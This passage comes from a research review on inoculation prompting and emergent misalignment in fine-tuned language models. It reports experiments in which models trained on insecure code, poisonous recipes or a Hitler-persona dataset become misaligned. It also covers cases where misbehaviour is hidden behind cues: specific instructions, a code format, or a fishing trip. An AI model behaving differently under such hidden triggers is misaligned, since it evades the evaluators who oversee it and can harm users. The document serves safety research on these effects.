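1. They took short mathematics questions and rewrote the answers in Spanish and in capital letters.
2. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on these answers. It then replied to unrelated questions in capitalized Spanish.
3. They repeated the training with "You always speak in Spanish" in front of every example.
4. They removed the instruction and asked the unrelated questions again. The model now replied in English, still often in capitals.

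An instruction about capitals had the opposite effect, and the model replied in Spanish with normal capitalization. The method also worked when the traits were in different examples. Without the instruction, a model trained on a half-Spanish, half-French dataset used Spanish about 60% of the time. When the instruction was added to only the Spanish half of the training data, the model reliably answered in French.

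Tan and colleagues think this works because the instruction makes the trait less surprising. Language models learn from prediction errors. If a model gives the correct next token a probability *p*, training pushes that token's score up in proportion to

1 − *p*

As a made-up example, suppose a model gives the first Spanish word of an answer a probability of 0.02 without the instruction and 0.95 with it. The push towards that word is one minus the probability, so the instruction reduces it from 0.98 to 0.05, about a twentieth as much. The instruction doesn't make the capitals any more predictable, so the model still learns them.

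If this is right, instructions should work best when they already produce the trait before training. Wichers and colleagues found this in a separate paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025). In one test, the training favoured answers that were both playful and brief. When the training prompts asked for brevity, the model became almost as playful as one trained normally, but hardly any briefer than before training.

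To reduce emergent misalignment, Tan and colleagues used the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant." It greatly reduced the broad misalignment caused by training on insecure code, cheating on tasks or odd aesthetic tastes, although the models still learned the narrow behaviour. Schreiber and Goldstein report a drop from roughly 20% to 3% in GPT-4.1-mini.

### When the cue comes back

An instruction that appears in every training example can also become a cue for the behaviour. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, tested this with an especially unpleasant persona. Their dataset had 90 questions with answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as Wagner as a favourite composer, along with 3,000 ordinary examples. The 90 questions all asked for the same unusual answer format. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on this data ten times with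 the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", then asked for the model's name in the unusual format:

| Instruction in training | Instruction in the test | How often the model said it was Hitler |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 31% |
| Adopt an unexpected character | None | 1% or less in seven of ten runs |
| Adopt an unexpected character | The same | Nearly 100% |
| Adopt an unexpected character | "When roleplaying, be funny!" | From 0% to 90%, depending on the run |

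(The last two rows leave out one run in which inoculation had failed.) The method had therefore made most of the behaviour depend on a cue, and when the cue was present the behaviour was stronger than before. Even the opposite instruction, never to adopt unexpected characters, often brought the persona back. A different inoculation prompt worked better, and only instructions very close to it revived the persona, so the outcome depends a lot on the prompt's wording.

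The teaching control had a similar hidden effect. GPT-4.1 models trained on it seemed well behaved, but gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the question came with a note about preparing materials for a class. Models trained on secure code did not give misaligned answers with that note. For GPT-4o models trained on the teaching control, the rate was only 0.3%.

Mixing in good data can have the same result. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful chats. On plain questions, it gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time, even when 90% of the data was insecure code. When it was instructed to answer inside a piece of Python code, the rate was 22.3% with just 20% insecure code. In another dataset, 20% of the recipes were poisonous, and all the poisonous ones were for fish. The model trained on it gave harmful suggestions to a user bored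 on a fishing trip 8.7% of the time, and never to one bored on a road trip.

Wang and colleagues had also mixed good and bad data, but their good data was secure code. Some misalignment appeared on ordinary questions when 75% of the code was insecure. The two studies graded answers differently, but a natural explanation for the contrast is that when the good examples are chats and the bad ones are code, the model can use the format to determine which behaviour to produce. If both are code, it has no such cue to tie the misalignment to.

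Later training on good examples may hide a trait as well. Wang and colleagues found that about 120 examples of secure code were enough to bring misalignment on their tests close to zero. Dubiński and colleagues trained a misaligned GPT-4o on 10,000 helpful chats, and it still gave ten times as many misaligned answers when asked to write them as code as it did otherwise. Even in code, only 0.41% of its answers were misaligned, so the chats had removed most of the problem.

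The cue can be as simple as response length. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a difference in length between the good and bad data explained most of its initial result, in which a handful of good examples seemed to undo emergent misalignment. After matching the lengths, the researchers could misalign and realign the same model repeatedly.

Inoculation is still useful, since a model that misbehaves only after a rare instruction is safer than one that misbehaves everywhere. It also leaves less misalignment behind when a model trains on answers it wrote itself. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on wrong answers to trivia questions, with an instruction that asked for wrong answers. When they gave the trained model that instruction again, it produced misaligned answers 21.6% of the time if another model had written the training answers, and 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had. In the second case,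 similar and opposite instructions had no effect.

### Three accounts of how far a behaviour spreads

These results allow a direct comparison between variety and two other explanations of generalization.

| Account | What decides how far a behaviour spreads | Prediction for insecure code |
|---|---|---|
| Variety of contexts | Which features of the context changed during training | It stays within coding requests |
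| Prior association | What the model already connects with the behaviour | It brings other malicious behaviour with it |
| Explaining away | Whether the context already makes the behaviour expected | It spreads less if the user asks for it |

The original experiment is evidence against variety being the only cause, because the trait spread even though the format hardly changed. The teaching control is stronger evidence, because the trait spread far less even though the data was at least as varied. Its requests gave a range of reasons for wanting insecure code.

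A constant cue is evidently not enough to confine a behaviour, so a defender of the variety account can't explain the effect of the teaching requests just by noting that every one mentioned a legitimate purpose. Tan and colleagues trained models on insecure code with one of two similarly worded instructions. One stated that the model's code often contains a subtle error, and the other only that users often ask for code. The first prevented emergent misalignment and the second did not, although each appeared in every example and was therefore an equally reliable cue. To confine a behaviour, the cue has to make it expected, or the data has to include examples without the cue in which the model behaves differently, like the helpful chats.

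Tan and colleagues also changed what a model associated with a cue. They first taught a small Qwen model to answer in capitals when told "You are Alice" and in Spanish when told "You are Bob". They then trained it on capitalized Spanish with one of these sentences in front. "You are Bob" held back the learning of Spanish about as well as a plain instruction to speak Spanish, but it had not worked before the model learned to associate Bob with Spanish. "You are Alice" was less effective against capitals. This is some of the best evidence for prior association, because the experimenters created the association. It also connects the second and third accounts, since a context can explain a behaviour away only if the model already associates the two.

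Explaining away does not easily account for the opposite instructions. "Never adopt any unexpected characters" gives a model no reason to claim to be Hitler, but it often had that effect. An instruction's resemblance to the training context seems to matter here, whatever the instruction means. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) supports this. Instructions revived a suppressed behaviour more strongly if they produced internal activity similar to that produced by the original instruction, and this similarity predicted the effect better than similarity between the texts did.

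Resemblance to the training data also matters without inoculation. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, measured how far 822 test prompts were from the training data in the model's internal activity before fine-tuning. The further away a prompt was, the less harmful the model's answers were after fine-tuning, with an average correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Training examples written as code caused, on average, about half as much misalignment on ordinary questions as examples with the same content written as advice.

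Li and colleagues take this as evidence against the idea that fine-tuning switches on a general evil persona. Four models that they simply instructed to be evil showed no consistent relationship with distance: two had strong correlations, but in opposite directions. They also tried to remove misalignment from a model trained on bad medical advice, using an internal direction taken from a model trained on insecure code, but misalignment rose from 4.5% to 15.3%. If the two models shared a single "evil" feature, it would have fallen. The features that Wang and colleagues found do influence behaviour, but how strongly they do so seems to depend on how close a question is to the training data.

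The prior-association account is weakest when researchers apply it only after seeing the results. Hardly anyone would have predicted that a taste for recorder solos leads to hostile answers, and it is too easy to decide afterwards that the model must have linked the two. Measurements made before training are a better test. Zhang and colleagues used a model's internal activity on each question before fine-tuning to predict between 20% and 50% of the variation in how harmful its answers later became. Some of the rest must depend on the training data, because different narrow datasets made the same model misaligned on different questions.
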